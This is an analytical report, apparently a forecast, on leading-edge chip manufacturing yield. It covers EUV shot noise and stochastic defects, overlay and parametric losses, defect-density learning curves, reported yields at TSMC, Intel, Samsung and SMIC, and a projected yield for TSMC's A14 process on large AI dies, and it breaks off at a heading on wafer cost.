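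The number of photons that form one contact (a hole that becomes a vertical connection) depends on the dose, the contact's area and the share of photons the resist absorbs. At a dose of 60 millijoules per square centimetre, about 41 EUV photons fall on each square nanometre. According to *EUV Shot Noise Impact on 7nm* by Fred Chen, a lithography researcher who has long warned that randomness limits EUV, an organic resist 30 nm thick absorbs about 14% of the photons, and a metal-oxide resist 20 nm thick absorbs about a third.

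| | 20 nm contact | 14 nm contact |
|---|---|---|
| Area of the round opening | 314 nm² | 154 nm² |
| Photons arriving at 60 mJ/cm² | 12,800 | 6,300 |
| Photons absorbed, organic resist | 1,800 | 870 |
| Standard deviation, organic resist | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Photons absorbed, metal-oxide resist | 4,200 | 2,100 |
| Standard deviation, metal-oxide resist | 1.5% | 2.2% |

The standard deviations follow from Poisson statistics, in which the typical variation is the square root of the average count. Even with a standard deviation of 3.4%, a large die has so many contacts that some are certain to receive a dose far from the average. At a pitch of 40 nm in both directions, a square centimetre has room for about 60 billion contacts or vias, and an 800 mm² die has room for 500 billion. About two in a billion lie more than six standard deviations from the average. On a completely filled die, about 1,000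 contacts would therefore receive a dose that is too high or too low by more than 20% if the contacts were 14 nm wide, or by more than 14% if they were 20 nm wide.

The resist adds to the randomness caused by photons. Each absorbed photon releases several electrons, which scatter over a few nanometres before they trigger the chemical change in the resist. The resist's molecules are also not perfectly evenly spread. Whether an underexposed contact fails depends on all of these effects and on the etching that follows.

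Measurements show that failures rise extremely fast as features shrink. In 2019, imec, a Belgian research centre for chip technology, described two "stochastic cliffs" in dense patterns. The number of missing contacts rises almost exponentially when contacts are printed slightly too small, and neighbouring contacts begin to merge when they are slightly too large. The sizes in between print reliably, but that range narrows as the pitch shrinks. In one pattern of lines and spaces, imec also found that some tiny bridges still formed between lines even in the middle of the range.

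*Current Challenges and Opportunities for EUV Lithography*, by Levinson and Brunner, compares stochastic defects with ordinary ones. Older geometric models predict that defects roughly triple from one node to the next, because they scale with the inverse cube of feature size, which is slightly steeper than the inverse square derived above. The stochastic defects the paper plots for one resist rise by orders of magnitude between the dimensions of the 7 nm and 5 nm nodes. *Stochastics* (Mack, 2025) cites a study in which shrinking features from 18 nm to 16 nm increased stochastic defects tenfold, while the inverse-square rule would predict an increase of only 27%.

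### From failure rates to defect density

To put stochastic failures into a yield formula, a forecaster multiplies the failure probability of one feature by the number of features per square centimetre. For vias at 40 nm pitch that fail once in a trillion times,

6 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁻¹² ≈ 0.06 defects per cm²

That one layer would account for nearly the entire D0 of the base-case die. Real layouts leave most of the possible via positions empty. If a tenth of them had vias, the layer would contribute 0.006 defects per cm², which would reduce the yield of an 800 mm² die by about 5%.

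Older targets are far too loose for this many features. NPTEL's lecture gives half a failure per billion vias as the rate for a good factory. At that rate, a fully filled layer at 40 nm pitch would have about 30 failed vias per square centimetre. *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?* gives a stricter limit for mass-produced logic, a contact failure rate below 3 × 10⁻¹¹. If a tenth of the positions were filled, a single layer at that limit would reduce yield to 83% for a 100 mm² phone chip and 22% for an 800 mm² AI chip.

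Published experiments report failure rates far higher than any of these. Chen's *Explaining ppm-level Stochastic Defectivity in a 3nm Via EUV Lithography Process* discusses 2025 measurements of vias about 22 nm wide at 40 nm pitch. Even at the best dose, roughly one in a million was missing or merged. No processor could work with that many failures, so commercial factories must achieve rates several orders of magnitude lower. This may be partly because manufacturers can forbid the layouts that fail most often. Chen cites work by Samsung and ASML that found a hundredfold difference in failure rates between patterns under the same conditions.

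Simulations can be just as pessimistic. One on the industry site SemiWiki converts the share of wrongly exposed pixels into 12 defects per cm² for lines at 50 nm pitch and 50 per cm² at 40 nm. At 12 defects per cm², practically no 100 mm² die would work, yet factories mass-produce chips with EUV layers at finer pitches. Such simulations are useful for the trend, here a fourfold rise in defects for a 20% smaller pitch, but their absolute numbers are a poor guide to a factory's yield.

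### Dose and machine speed

The direct way to reduce photon noise is to use more light. Noise falls only with the square root of the photon count, so doubling the dose cuts noise by 29%. At a given light power, doubling the dose also makes the exposure take about twice as long, so the machine prints roughly half as many wafers per hour. SemiWiki's *Closing the Stochastics Resolution Gap* (2025) calls this a costly tradeoff.

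A 14 nm contact would need a dose of about 122 mJ/cm² to absorb as many photons as a 20 nm contact does at 60 mJ/cm². Even that may not be enough, because narrower features need a thinner resist, which absorbs fewer photons. The resist has to be thinner because tall, thin structures collapse. Chen (2025) therefore argues in *Stochastic Effects Blur the Resolution Limit of EUV Lithography* that dose should rise with the inverse cube of the pitch. By that rule, a 0.7× shrink raises the dose from 60 to 175 mJ/cm².

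Higher doses could greatly slow early production machines. Chen's earlier article on shot noise cites a 2017 result of 126 wafers per hour at 20 mJ/cm² with a 207-watt light source. Engineers were then exposing contacts of about 20 nm at around 80 mJ/cm², which Chen estimates would have cut output to about 30 wafers per hour. A commenter on Mack's article says light sources at customers' factories now reach 500 to 600 watts, with 1,000 watts in research. If so, power has increased enough since 2017 to double the dose at the same speed, which is about what one 0.7× shrink requires under the less steep, inverse-square rule.

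Levinson and Brunner describe a three-way trade-off between resolution, dose and process control, in which a factory can set any two and those determine the third. Manufacturers need process control to make working chips, so finer resolution requires a higher dose. In 2018 they concluded that no data supported producing working chips with tight pitches at doses below 60 mJ/cm².

Outsiders don't agree on what dose TSMC uses. In the discussion under Mack's article, one participant guesses 40 to 50 mJ/cm². Chen infers from TSMC's statements about productivity that the company favoured speed over lower noise, perhaps with a more absorbent resist. Another participant replies that this choice isn't a problem if it doesn't hurt yield.

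More light also helps only up to a point. In imec's tests, a higher dose reduced tiny bridges but didn't reduce broken lines or lower the floor. Chen argues in the newsletter *Exposing EUV* that at high doses the randomness of the electrons outweighs that of the photons.

A manufacturer can partly choose whether smaller features lower yield or raise the cost of a wafer. A higher exposure dose protects yield, but the factory then needs more machines for the same output, which makes each wafer more expensive. A forecast that adds the full yield penalty of a low dose to the full wafer cost of a high one would therefore count the same problem twice.

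### imec's model of EUV yield

In *Study of EUV stochastic defect on wafer yield* (2024), Tsai, Chang and colleagues at imec added stochastic defects to an ordinary yield model to study how yield changes when EUV replaces immersion lithography. Immersion lithography is an older method that uses deep ultraviolet light with water between the lens and the wafer. It needs several masks for one fine layer, while EUV may need just one. Using fewer masks should mean fewer defects, unless each EUV exposure creates many more than an immersion exposure does.

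*IMEC’s Advanced Node Yield Model Now Addresses EUV Stochastics* (Chen, 2025) describes a model that multiplies a fixed systematic yield of 98% by a Poisson yield for a 1 cm² die. The defect density is the sum of the defects per cm² added by each mask used for three metal layers and the two via layers between them. Each immersion mask adds 0.005 defects per cm² at any pitch. The figure for an EUV mask rises steeply at pitches just below 40 nm and reaches 0.057 at the tight metal pitch of the model's 5 nm node.

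In the model, EUV has a slightly higher yield than immersion at the 7 nm node, because the pitches are loose enough that using fewer masks matters more. At 5 nm, EUV has the lower yield, and yield falls as EUV replaces more immersion masks. One EUV exposure at 0.057 reduces yield as much as eleven immersion masks.

The model's absolute defect densities are probably too high. Five layers with one such EUV exposure each would together have 0.285 defects per cm². Including the systematic loss, a 1 cm² die would then have a yield of 74%, but an 800 mm² die would have only 10%, or 18% with clustering at α = 3. Epoch AI estimates a yield of 40 to 70% for Nvidia's B200 die, which is about that size and comes from TSMC's 5 nm family. Even if those five layers caused every defect on the B200 die, each could have at most 0.013 defects per cm² at 60% yield, or 0.023 at 40%. The other layers have defects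 too, so the true figure should be lower. Any salvaged dies counted in Epoch AI's estimate would explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

The model could be too pessimistic for several reasons. Participants in Chen's forum thread *imec study of EUV stochastic defects in wafer yield at SPIE 2024* point out that the model is based on simple patterns of lines and spaces, whereas a real chip has more varied shapes and a manufacturer checks its model against electrical tests and finished wafers. One of them doubts that imec has access to such production data. Later steps can also smooth a ragged resist pattern before the etch transfers it to the chip, so some defects visible in the resist never reach the circuit. Chen read the paper and found that its defect densities depend on assumptions in earlier papers, although the trend was as expected.

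The sharp rise below 40 nm is more credible than the value of 0.057, since imec's earlier experiments and Levinson and Brunner's data show the same shape. Manufacturers also act as if the rise is real. Chen notes that they use multi-patterning at pitches of about 30 nm and below, even though an EUV machine can in principle print such lines in one exposure. Splitting a layer into two exposures requires an extra mask, but it gives each exposure a looser pitch and so avoids the sharp rise.

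### The gap between laboratory and production

One measure of the problem is the gap between the smallest features a machine can print and the smallest a factory can print reliably. Chris Mack, chief technology officer of the measurement company Fractilia, writes that chipmakers have printed EUV features with a half-pitch of 12 nm in the laboratory, while most production remains at 16 to 18 nm. If a manufacturer could print reliably at 12 nm on every layer, the same circuit would take up 44 to 56% less area. That is an upper limit, because lithography is not the only thing that restricts how closely transistors can sit.

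Fractilia claims that random variation costs manufacturers hundreds of millions of dollars per factory and is the biggest barrier to high yield at advanced nodes. It sells tools for measuring stochastic effects, so it has reason to make the problem sound large, and no independent figure supports the dollar estimate. The resolution gap is easier to check, since the tightest metal layer of Intel's 18A has a half-pitch of 16 nm, at the edge of Mack's range. Gabor of IBM, which doesn't sell such tools, similarly writes in *Beyond High-NA EUV* that stochastic variability is increasingly the dominant limit on manufacturing, ahead of resolution.

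Of the several ways manufacturers can narrow the gap, better resists may be the most valuable. As the table of photon counts shows, a 14 nm contact in a metal-oxide resist absorbs more photons than a 20 nm contact in an organic one, without any increase in dose. SemiWiki reports that these resists are entering production. So far, though, Chen describes them as a material for lines and spaces, and contacts still rely mainly on organic resists. In Chen's simulation of metal-oxide lines at 40 nm pitch, the break rate can also exceed one in a trillion per short stretch of line, which would still be too high for a large die.

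Etching and deposition, controlled almost one atomic layer at a time, can smooth rough edges after the exposure. The benefit depends on the pattern.

Changes to the mask have produced the largest measured reduction in random failures. Before making a mask, engineers distort its shapes so that the pattern prints correctly, a step called optical proximity correction. The software normally optimises for the correct average shape. Latypov's *Siemens-imec collaboration reduces stochastic failures in EUV lithography by orders of magnitude* describes a version that also minimises the chance of a random failure, which makes the edges slightly less accurate. On test wafers in 2025, this version reduced the probability of failure by a factor of ten to a hundred. Siemens sells the software, but imec made the measurements. If a tenfold reduction carried over to production, it would offset the increase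 that Mack cites for a shrink from 18 to 16 nm.

High-NA EUV reduces the effect of random fluctuations without delivering more photons for a given dose. Its sharper image makes the edge between exposed and unexposed resist steeper, so a fluctuation moves the edge less. Intel has used it in volume production on some layers of its Panther Lake laptop processors, and Evertiq's *Intel Foundry and ASML report High NA EUV production milestone* (2026) puts the total at more than a million wafers, including tool testing and research. According to *인텔·ASML, 하이 NA EUV 양산 확대⋯웨이퍼 100만장 적용* (황, 2026), Intel says the results match or exceed those of older EUV machines on the same patterns. Intel has not released defect densities, and the comparison doesn't show how well High-NA EUV prints patterns that the older machines can't.

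Gabor argues for even shorter wavelengths, from 2.5 to 4.5 nm. At the same dose, these would provide only a third to a fifth as many photons as today's EUV, but Gabor expects a steeper image to make up for the loss. The proposal needs new light sources, masks and resists, so it has little bearing on chips made before the mid-2030s.

The defects are also hard to find. An electron microscope can show a single missing contact, but imec estimated that scanning a whole wafer this way would take months. Optical inspection covers whole wafers quickly, and the industry prefers it for detecting defect densities as low as 0.01 per cm², or about seven defects per wafer. But defects show up only as slight changes in brightness, and imec wasn't sure that optical inspection could detect every kind of stochastic failure. A factory may therefore learn about a rare failure only when finished dies fail their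 tests.

### Misaligned layers

Overlay error is the distance by which a layer misses its intended position relative to the layers below. The same error has a larger effect on smaller features. Suppose a via and the wire beneath it are both 16 nm wide, and the next wire is 16 nm away. If the via shifts 4 nm toward the next wire, the contact width and the gap to that wire both shrink by a quarter. If the widths and the gap were 40 nm, the same shift would reduce them by only a tenth.

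Overlay, feature width and roughness together determine where the edges of features end up, which is what ultimately matters. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so two errors of 2 nm typically total 2.8 nm. Stochastic effects also shift whole features at random, and a better alignment system can't remove those shifts. In a 2017 simulation study by GlobalFoundries and Fractilia, which Chen summarises in the article on shot noise, they were around 2 nm in either direction.

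Multi-patterning makes alignment harder because separate exposures have to line up within one layer as well as between layers. Backside power delivery also makes alignment harder. To reach the back of the transistors, the factory bonds the wafer to a second one and grinds away most of the original silicon. This slightly distorts the wafer, and the new wiring has to line up with transistors built before the distortion.

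### Faults that repeat

Systematic losses recur in the same kinds of places, such as a layout shape that always prints poorly or a region near the wafer's edge. Engineers can usually correct them once they find the cause, so these losses are worst on a new process. imec's fixed 98% suits a mature process better than one in its first year.

Mask contamination is a systematic fault that is especially damaging for reticle-sized dies. A particle on the mask prints the same defect in every exposure. If each exposure holds eight phone chips, a fatal defect ruins one chip in eight, but if each exposure holds a single 800 mm² die, it ruins every die on the wafer.

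A thin membrane called a pellicle can keep particles away from the mask's surface, where they would be in focus. EUV pellicles are hard to make because almost every material absorbs EUV light, and none were commercially available when Levinson and Brunner wrote in 2018. They describe an alternative in which the factory prints a special test wafer, inspects it for repeated defects, cleans the mask if it finds any, and strips and reprints the affected product wafers before etching. This works but disrupts production. Chen has more recently suggested that printing without pellicles helps explain some very low EUV yields.

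### Dies that work but miss their targets

Parametric loss is the loss of working dies that are too slow or too power-hungry to sell as intended. It comes from small differences between transistors, which matter more as transistors shrink. Semiconductor Engineering's *Making Random Variation Less Random* quotes David Fried of Lam Research, who says that variation in transistor length is much smaller in absolute terms at 5 nm than at 60 nm. As a share of the intended length, it has stayed the same or grown.

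The losses can be severe when a process is out of control. *The Threat of Semiconductor Variability*, an older IEEE Spectrum article, describes batches in which more than half of the chips ran 30% slower than intended or used ten times the proper standby power. Manufacturers could sell some of these chips at a discount.

Random variation within a die puts large dies at less of a disadvantage than defects do. A processor can run only as fast as its slowest signal path allows, and a larger die has more paths, so its slowest one is likely to be slightly slower. Suppose the delays of independent paths vary with a standard deviation of 2%. The slowest of 10,000 critical paths is then typically about 7.4% slower than average, and the slowest of 80,000 is about 8.4% slower. Random variation in leakage, the current that flows through transistors when they are off, tends to average out over billions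 of transistors, so a die that is leaky overall has usually come from a wafer, or part of one, on which the whole process drifted.

Nanosheet transistors add new sources of variation. To make them, a factory grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, etches away the silicon-germanium, and fills the narrow gaps around the remaining sheets with the gate's insulator and metal. Each sheet must be the right thickness, and the etch must clear the gaps completely without thinning the silicon. The chipmaker does gain some control, because film growth sets the thickness of a sheet, whereas patterning and etching set the width of a fin.

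If one of three sheets in a nanosheet transistor conducts poorly, the transistor can lose up to a third of its current and still switch, but more slowly. Some manufacturing faults on nanosheet processes such as N2 and A14 will therefore produce slow dies instead of dies that don't work. TSMC's yield of close to 90% for A14 test memory would not reflect such faults unless the company also tested the memory at full speed.

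## Projecting the yield of a new process

Every process has far more defects when it is new than when it is mature. Three quarters before TSMC's 5 nm family entered mass production, its defect density was about 0.33 per cm², which would have given an 800 mm² die a yield of 15% (with α = 3). Nvidia's yield on dies of that size in the same family is now an estimated 60%. A yield forecast for A14 therefore needs a defect density, the date it applies to, and an estimate of how fast it will fall.

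### How a factory finds and removes defects

Yield learning is a cycle that starts with test chips. Engineers fill them with structures that each isolate one type of failure. A long folded wire stops conducting if a piece of metal is missing. Current flows between two interlocking metal combs, which should never touch, if a speck connects them. A chain of millions of vias stops conducting if a single via fails.

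Inspection machines scan a sample of wafers after the most delicate manufacturing steps and record where anything looks wrong. Once the last layer is on, fine probes touch each die and test it electrically. Memory is especially useful for diagnosing defects because the tester can list the address of every failed cell. A single dead cell suggests a small local defect, a dead pair suggests a bad shared contact, and a dead row suggests a break in the wire that selects it.

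Engineers compare these failures with the inspection records. If a particle landed where a die later failed, they can identify a suspect layer and usually a suspect machine. If the records show nothing there, they cut through the spot with an ion beam and examine the cross-section in an electron microscope. This is slow, so they do it only for the failures that reduce yield the most.

The last step is to change something, such as an etch recipe, a cleaning schedule or a layout rule. Engineers usually run half a batch of wafers with the change and half without, then compare the results. If the change works, they apply it to every machine and move on to the next-largest cause.

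A wafer can take up to four months to finish, so engineers can run about three successive trials a year of a change whose effect appears only in finished dies. Factories get around this by running many experiments at once and by building wafers with only the few layers they need to test.

If each round removes the same share of the defects that engineers are able to remove, defect density falls quickly at first and then levels off:

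D(t) = D∞ + (D_start − D∞)·exp(−t/τ)

D∞ is the floor that the process approaches, and τ is the time it takes to remove 63% of the excess above that floor.

### Why volume and variety speed up learning

Small improvements are hard to detect. If a change lowers D0 from 0.10 to 0.09 per cm², the yield of a 100 mm² die rises from 90.5% to 91.4%. Engineers need about 8,000 dies, or a dozen wafers, from each half of the experiment before that difference is twice its standard error. Defect density also varies from wafer to wafer, so in practice they need many more.

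Finding rare faults requires high production volume for the same reason. A type of fault that adds 0.001 defects per cm² occurs less than once per wafer on average, yet a dozen such types would together reduce the yield of an 800 mm² die by 9%.

Variety helps because each product has its own layout, and a pattern that prints badly may appear in only a few layouts. TSMC names production volume and product diversity as the main drivers of defect reduction, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*. New Kerala's *TSMC Unveils 2nm Roadmap and Advanced Packaging Breakthroughs at Symposium* (2026) reported that by May 2026 the company had received about 25 finished designs for its 2 nm process, with more than 70 others in development. On the October earnings call that 张 transcribed, Wei said more customers were taking part in A14's development than in N2's at the same stage.

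N2 should also benefit from higher output. Nenni (2026), in *Dr. Cliff Hou and the TSMC N2 Process Technology*, reports that TSMC expects to make 45% more wafers in N2's first year than in the previous generation's, using five factory phases. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (2026) suggests running these phases in parallel may speed up learning, since each produces its own defect data and they share fixes. TSMC says N2 is on a better learning curve than N3, but it also credits other changes, so the effect of the parallel factories is unknown.

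A manufacturer can also learn from an earlier process. TSMC's 10 nm node was short-lived and served largely as practice for N7, according to WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Talks 7nm, 5nm, Yield, And Next-Gen 5G And HPC Packaging*. Between the two, the gate pitch shrank from 66 to 57 nm and the metal pitch only from 42 to 40 nm, so many of the fixes presumably carried over. TSMC said N7's defect density then fell faster than any earlier process's. A14 could benefit similarly from N2, since both use nanosheets.

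Machine learning now helps with several of these steps. TSMC uses it to choose machine settings and to decide from live sensor data when a chamber needs cleaning. The only measured effect Tom's Hardware reports is that AI-assisted comparison of new machines' verification data cut the time needed to validate them and reach volume production by more than 20%. That brings capacity online sooner, but the figure doesn't measure defect density, so a forecaster doesn't yet have good reason to assume that AI will make yields recover faster than they used to.

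### TSMC's defect-density curves

In April 2025 TSMC published a chart of defect density for N7, N5, N3 and N2, from three quarters before mass production to six quarters after. The chart shows how the curves compare but gives no actual defect densities. Tom's Hardware printed a version redrawn by an AI image generator, so measuring its curves wouldn't be useful.

Accounts of the chart differ slightly. The headline in Tom's Hardware puts N2's defect density below N3's at the same stage, while the article's text says it started above N5's and then closely followed N3's. TweakTown's *TSMC's new 2nm node progressing smoothly* puts N2 level with N5 and better than both N3 and N7. In both accounts, N2 was not clearly worse than N3, the process before it, even though it introduced a new kind of transistor.

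Absolute defect densities are available for the two older processes. Cutress (2020), in *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’*, reports that N7 had reached 0.09 defects per cm² three quarters after volume production began, and that N5 stood at 0.10 to 0.11 in August 2020, early in its volume production. TSMC expected N5 to drop below 0.10 in the following quarter. In the forum thread *TSM Defect Density Trend and Projection for 5nm*, the user hskuo reads the end of TSMC's projection for N5 as about 0.06.

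| Process | Time relative to mass production | D0 (per cm²) | Yield of an 800 mm² die (α = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| N7 and N5 | three quarters before | about 0.33 | 15% |
| N5 | about one quarter after | 0.10–0.11 | 46–49% |
| N7 | three quarters after | 0.09 | 52% |
| N5 | later, as projected in 2020 | about 0.06 | 64% |

Between the first and last known points, N7's defect density fell by an average of 20% a quarter and N5's by 25%. At those rates, defect density halves about every seven to nine months, though the decline has to slow as it approaches the floor.

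The projected 0.06 is close to the 0.070 that Epoch AI's yield estimate for the B200 implies, leaving aside any salvaged dies.

### A14's memory test chip

The only public yield figures for A14 come from test memory. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* reports that the yield of a 256-megabit SRAM array was above 80% in April 2026 and close to 90% in July. N2's yield was above 50% in April 2023 and above 80% a year later. A14 therefore passed 80% nine or ten quarters before its planned volume production in the second half of 2028, compared with about six quarters for N2.

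This lead of three or four quarters is the best evidence that A14 is going well. In September, TweakTown's *TSMC reportedly begins pilot production of 1.4nm chips on A14 node* (2026) also described A14's yields as beating targets. But the comparison depends on the launch date as well as on defects, and TSMC sets that date partly by when factories and customers' designs will be ready. The N2 figure may also overstate N2's progress. A post on SemiWiki says that yields exceeded 80% "in certain batches", and the average would have reached that level later.

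Converting the percentage into a defect density requires the area of the test chip. If the chip is only the memory array, about 7 mm², a 90% yield implies a D0 of 1.6 per cm², and an 800 mm² die would yield less than 1%. But the memory may be part of a larger chip. Cutress (2019) noted in *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* that memory took up only 30% of the area of a 5 nm test chip TSMC presented in 2019. With the same proportions, A14's test chip would cover about 22 mm², which implies a D0 of 0.48 per cm² and a yield of 9% for the 800 mm² die.

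Even the implied D0 may be too low for a processor. Memory arrays often include spare rows and columns that can replace faulty ones, which hides some of the defects. Their layout is also regular, and engineers tune the process for it, whereas logic contains many different shapes. An array uses mostly the lower layers of wiring, so defects in the upper layers rarely affect its yield.

Converting a memory yield into a D0 can also give a value several times too high, as the N5 test chip shows. Its average yield was 80%, with no repair circuits, on what Cutress estimated to be 17.9 mm². That implies a D0 of 1.27 and a yield of 32% for a 100 mm² phone chip. An analyst at WikiChip told Cutress that 32% seemed a little low for a process in risk production. On TSMC's own curve for N5, D0 was about 0.33 three quarters before mass production, roughly a quarter of the calculated value. The test results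 may have been several months old when TSMC presented them, and memory cells pack features more tightly than most logic, so more of their defects are fatal.

Memory yields are more useful for measuring the rate of improvement, because the unknown area cancels out when two yields are compared. N2's rise from 50% to 80% means its defects fell by about two thirds in a year, or 9% a month, which matches N5. A14's rise from 80% to 90% would mean its defects halved in three months. But "above 80%" and "close to 90%" are imprecise, and if the true figures were 82% and 88%, defects fell by only about a third.

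### Intel's 18A

The yield of Intel's 18A process depends heavily on die size. TechSpot relayed a report by the Korean newspaper Chosun that yields were below 10%. At the defect density Intel disclosed in September 2024, 0.4 defects per cm², yields would be that low only for a die near the reticle limit, not for a 114 mm² laptop die.

In late 2025 John Pitzer, who runs Intel's investor relations, admitted that yield gains had been "erratic" before Lip-Bu Tan became chief executive that March, according to Overclock3D's *Intel confirms steady 18A yield improvements and 14A progress*. Pitzer said that 18A yield was now improving by about 7% a month, the industry average for a new process.

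The 7% monthly improvement could apply to the yield itself or to the defect density, and the difference is large. If the yield grows by 7% a month, a die that starts at a 50% yield reaches 75% after six months. If the defect density falls by 7% a month, the same die reaches only 64%. The second reading is at least realistic, because N7's defect density fell by an average of 7% a month, although Pitzer's words fit the first one better. Yield can't keep growing by 7% a month for long, because it can't exceed 100%.

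The most recent estimate comes from John Vinh, an analyst at the investment bank KeyBanc. He wrote that 18A's yield had risen to 85% from 65% a quarter earlier, as Lapedus (2026) reports in *Intel Posts Results, Losses Mount For Foundry Unit*. If both figures refer to a 114 mm² die, D0 fell from 0.41 to 0.15 per cm², a 64% drop in one quarter, compared with about 25% a quarter for N5. The starting point is also odd, because it would mean that 18A's defect density was no lower in early 2026 than in September 2024.

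A more likely explanation is that KeyBanc's 65% reflected losses from dies that worked but were too slow or used too much power. Intel could have recovered many of these by adjusting the process or loosening the product specification, which would have raised yield sharply without a matching drop in defects. If so, it is a mistake to calculate D0 from the 65%, and 0.15 is the better estimate.

Intel's own statements are consistent with this but less detailed. Intel (2026) told investors in July that 18A output had increased meaningfully and that yields "continue to track ahead". Hsiao (2026) reported in *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* that Intel had cut 18A costs by 40% by October. A rise in yield from 65% to 85% would lower the cost of a die by only 24%, so either wafers must also have become cheaper or the 40% must be measured from an earlier date, when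 yield was below 65%.

### Samsung and SMIC

New Kerala puts the yield of Samsung's 2 nm process in the mid-50s percent as of May 2026 but gives no die area. The first products on a new Samsung process are usually phone chips, so 100 mm² is a fair assumption. With that area, the yield implies a D0 of 0.66.

| Process | Reported yield | Reported by | Assumed die area | Implied D0 (α = 3) | Yield at 800 mm² |
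|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 18A, early 2026 | 65% | KeyBanc, in Lapedus | 114 mm² | 0.41 | 11% |
| Intel 18A, mid-2026 | 85% | KeyBanc, in Lapedus | 114 mm² | 0.15 | 37% |
| Samsung 2 nm, May 2026 | about 55% | New Kerala | 100 mm² | 0.66 | 5% |

The Samsung estimate is sensitive to the assumed die area. If the die measured 150 mm², D0 would be 0.44 and the large die would yield 10%. Neither result would appeal to a designer of large AI chips, although a design with many spare units could achieve a higher yield.

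Samsung's previous generation suggests that not every process recovers from low yields. TechPowerUp reported rumours that the first version of Samsung's 3 nm process reached yields of 50 to 60%, against a target of 70%, and that the second version reached 20%. Qualcomm, an American designer of phone chips, chose TSMC alone for its next flagship processor.

Export controls prevent SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, from buying EUV machines, so it makes 7 nm chips with deep ultraviolet light and multi-patterning. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield of Huawei's Ascend 910C, an AI accelerator made on that process, had reached almost 40%, up from 20% a year before. If these yields are for single dies of about 665 mm², D0 halved from 0.32 to 0.16 defects per cm². Accelerators usually have spare cores, which let some dies with defects still work, so the true defect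 density was probably higher.

Mask counts can be used to estimate roughly how much yield is lost by making 5 nm-class chips without EUV. Cutress estimated in 2019 that N5 needed 75 to 80 masks with EUV and would have needed more than 110 without it. If each mask adds the same number of defects, leaving out EUV raises D0 by about 40% and lowers the yield of the base-case die from 60% to 50%. That drop is smaller than the gap between Samsung's reported yield and TSMC's. Aligning the extra exposures may be a bigger problem than the added defects. SMIC also has fewer customers and wafers to learn from.

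### Do yields fall as features shrink?

TSMC's record doesn't show a lasting decline in yield with newer processes, although the physics suggests there should be one, because smaller defects become fatal and random printing failures become more common as transistors shrink. N5 had fewer defects than N7 at the same age, which Cutress attributed partly to EUV replacing about four exposure steps with one. N2 later matched or beat N3.

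These charts are limited evidence because TSMC chooses what to publish and decides when "mass production" begins. A difficult process can look better if the company waits longer to declare it ready. The absolute figures also cover only N7 and N5. For N3 and N2, outsiders have only relative curves and general statements such as "good yield". ComputerBase, a German technology site, ran a headline saying that N3P, a later version of N3, was struggling with yield, although TSMC's smooth curves show no sign of such a problem.

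Financial results aren't enough to determine the yield of a new process. TSMC's gross margin fell in the third quarter of 2026 because of growing N2 shipments, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). But a new process lowers margins even when yield is good, because the factory has to depreciate expensive new machines before it is running at full volume.

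The claim is therefore true in a narrower sense. Each new process starts with a low yield, and a leading manufacturer can bring it back to about the old level within a year or two. Smaller features make that recovery slower and more expensive, and fewer companies manage it. It is normal for only 15 percent of large dies to work before launch, but if the yield is still that low two years later, customers have usually gone elsewhere.

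A forecast of AI hardware that assumes a permanent loss of yield with every node would therefore be too pessimistic for TSMC and possibly too optimistic for its rivals. The whole industry also becomes more dependent on TSMC's ability to repeat the recovery.

### Projecting A14

A projection can start from the N7 and N5 curves and then adjust for what is known about the new process.

1. Choose a starting density, a floor and a rate of learning from earlier processes by the same manufacturer.
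2. Decide whether the new process is likely to be ahead of that curve or behind it, using test-chip results and the number of new technologies it introduces.
3. Read off D0 at launch, after one year and after two years.
4. Convert each D0 into a yield for the die in question, with a stated α.

For A14, take a density of 0.33 three quarters before volume production and a floor of 0.06. To pass through N7's known value of 0.09, τ has to be about 2.7 quarters. N5 learned faster, with a τ of about 2.2. The central case uses the slower rate, which gives a D0 at launch of

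0.06 + 0.27·exp(−3/2.7) ≈ 0.15

and about 0.08 a year later.

The favourable case uses N5's rate and assumes A14 is three quarters further along the curve, in line with its lead over N2 in memory yield. A14 also uses neither backside power delivery nor High-NA EUV, so it avoids their risks.

The pessimistic case doubles the central case's defect densities. A full 0.7× shrink would have that effect if the factory became no cleaner. A14's shrink is much smaller, fitting only about 20% more into the same area than N2, but the extra margin allows for random printing failures, which can rise much faster than the geometric rule predicts.

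| Case | At launch (late 2028) | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | D0 0.08, yield 56% | D0 0.063, yield 63% | D0 0.060, yield 64% |
| Central | D0 0.15, yield 36% | D0 0.08, yield 56% | D0 0.065, yield 62% |
| Pessimistic | D0 0.30, yield 17% | D0 0.16, yield 34% | D0 0.13, yield 41% |

The yields are for an 800 mm² die with α = 3 and no salvage. The choice of model matters most in the pessimistic case, where the Poisson formula would lower the launch yield from 17% to 9%. These yields exclude systematic and parametric losses. If those losses remove 5% of the dies, the central yields fall to 35%, 53% and 59%. The losses could easily be larger in the first year.

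The memory results are a weak check on the central estimate of 0.15. They imply a D0 between 0.48 and 1.6 in July 2026, about nine quarters before launch. If D0 falls by 20 to 25% a quarter, it will be between 0.04 and 0.23 at launch. The central estimate lies inside this range, but the range is wide enough to include almost any reasonable estimate.

In the central case, a wafer carries 23 good dies at launch and 40 two years later, so at a constant wafer price the cost of each die falls by about 41%. This gives designers of large accelerators a strong reason to wait, and in the past they have. The N5 family entered volume production in 2020, and Nvidia's B200 followed about four years later. Makers of phone chips and small processor dies usually adopt a new process first and pay for much of the work of improving its yield.

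Competition could shorten the wait for large dies. Nenni reports that TSMC expects wafer shipments for AI accelerators to grow elevenfold between 2022 and 2026, and shipments of dies larger than 500 mm² to grow sixfold, so AI companies now have the money and volume to be early customers. If the first large A14 dies arrive about a year after launch, in late 2029, the best single estimate of their yield is 56%, with a plausible range of 34–63%. If they arrive at launch, the estimate drops to 36% and the range widens to 17–56%.

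## Estimating wafer cost and cost per transistor

A projected yield gives the number of good dies on a wafer. Estimating cost per transistor also requires the price of the wafer, which TSMC negotiates privately with each customer. Outsiders rely on leaks and analysts' estimates, which for N2 range from $25,000 to $30,000. A rough estimate of what a wafer costs to make helps a forecaster judge which of these prices are more plausible.

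### From factory cost to wafer cost

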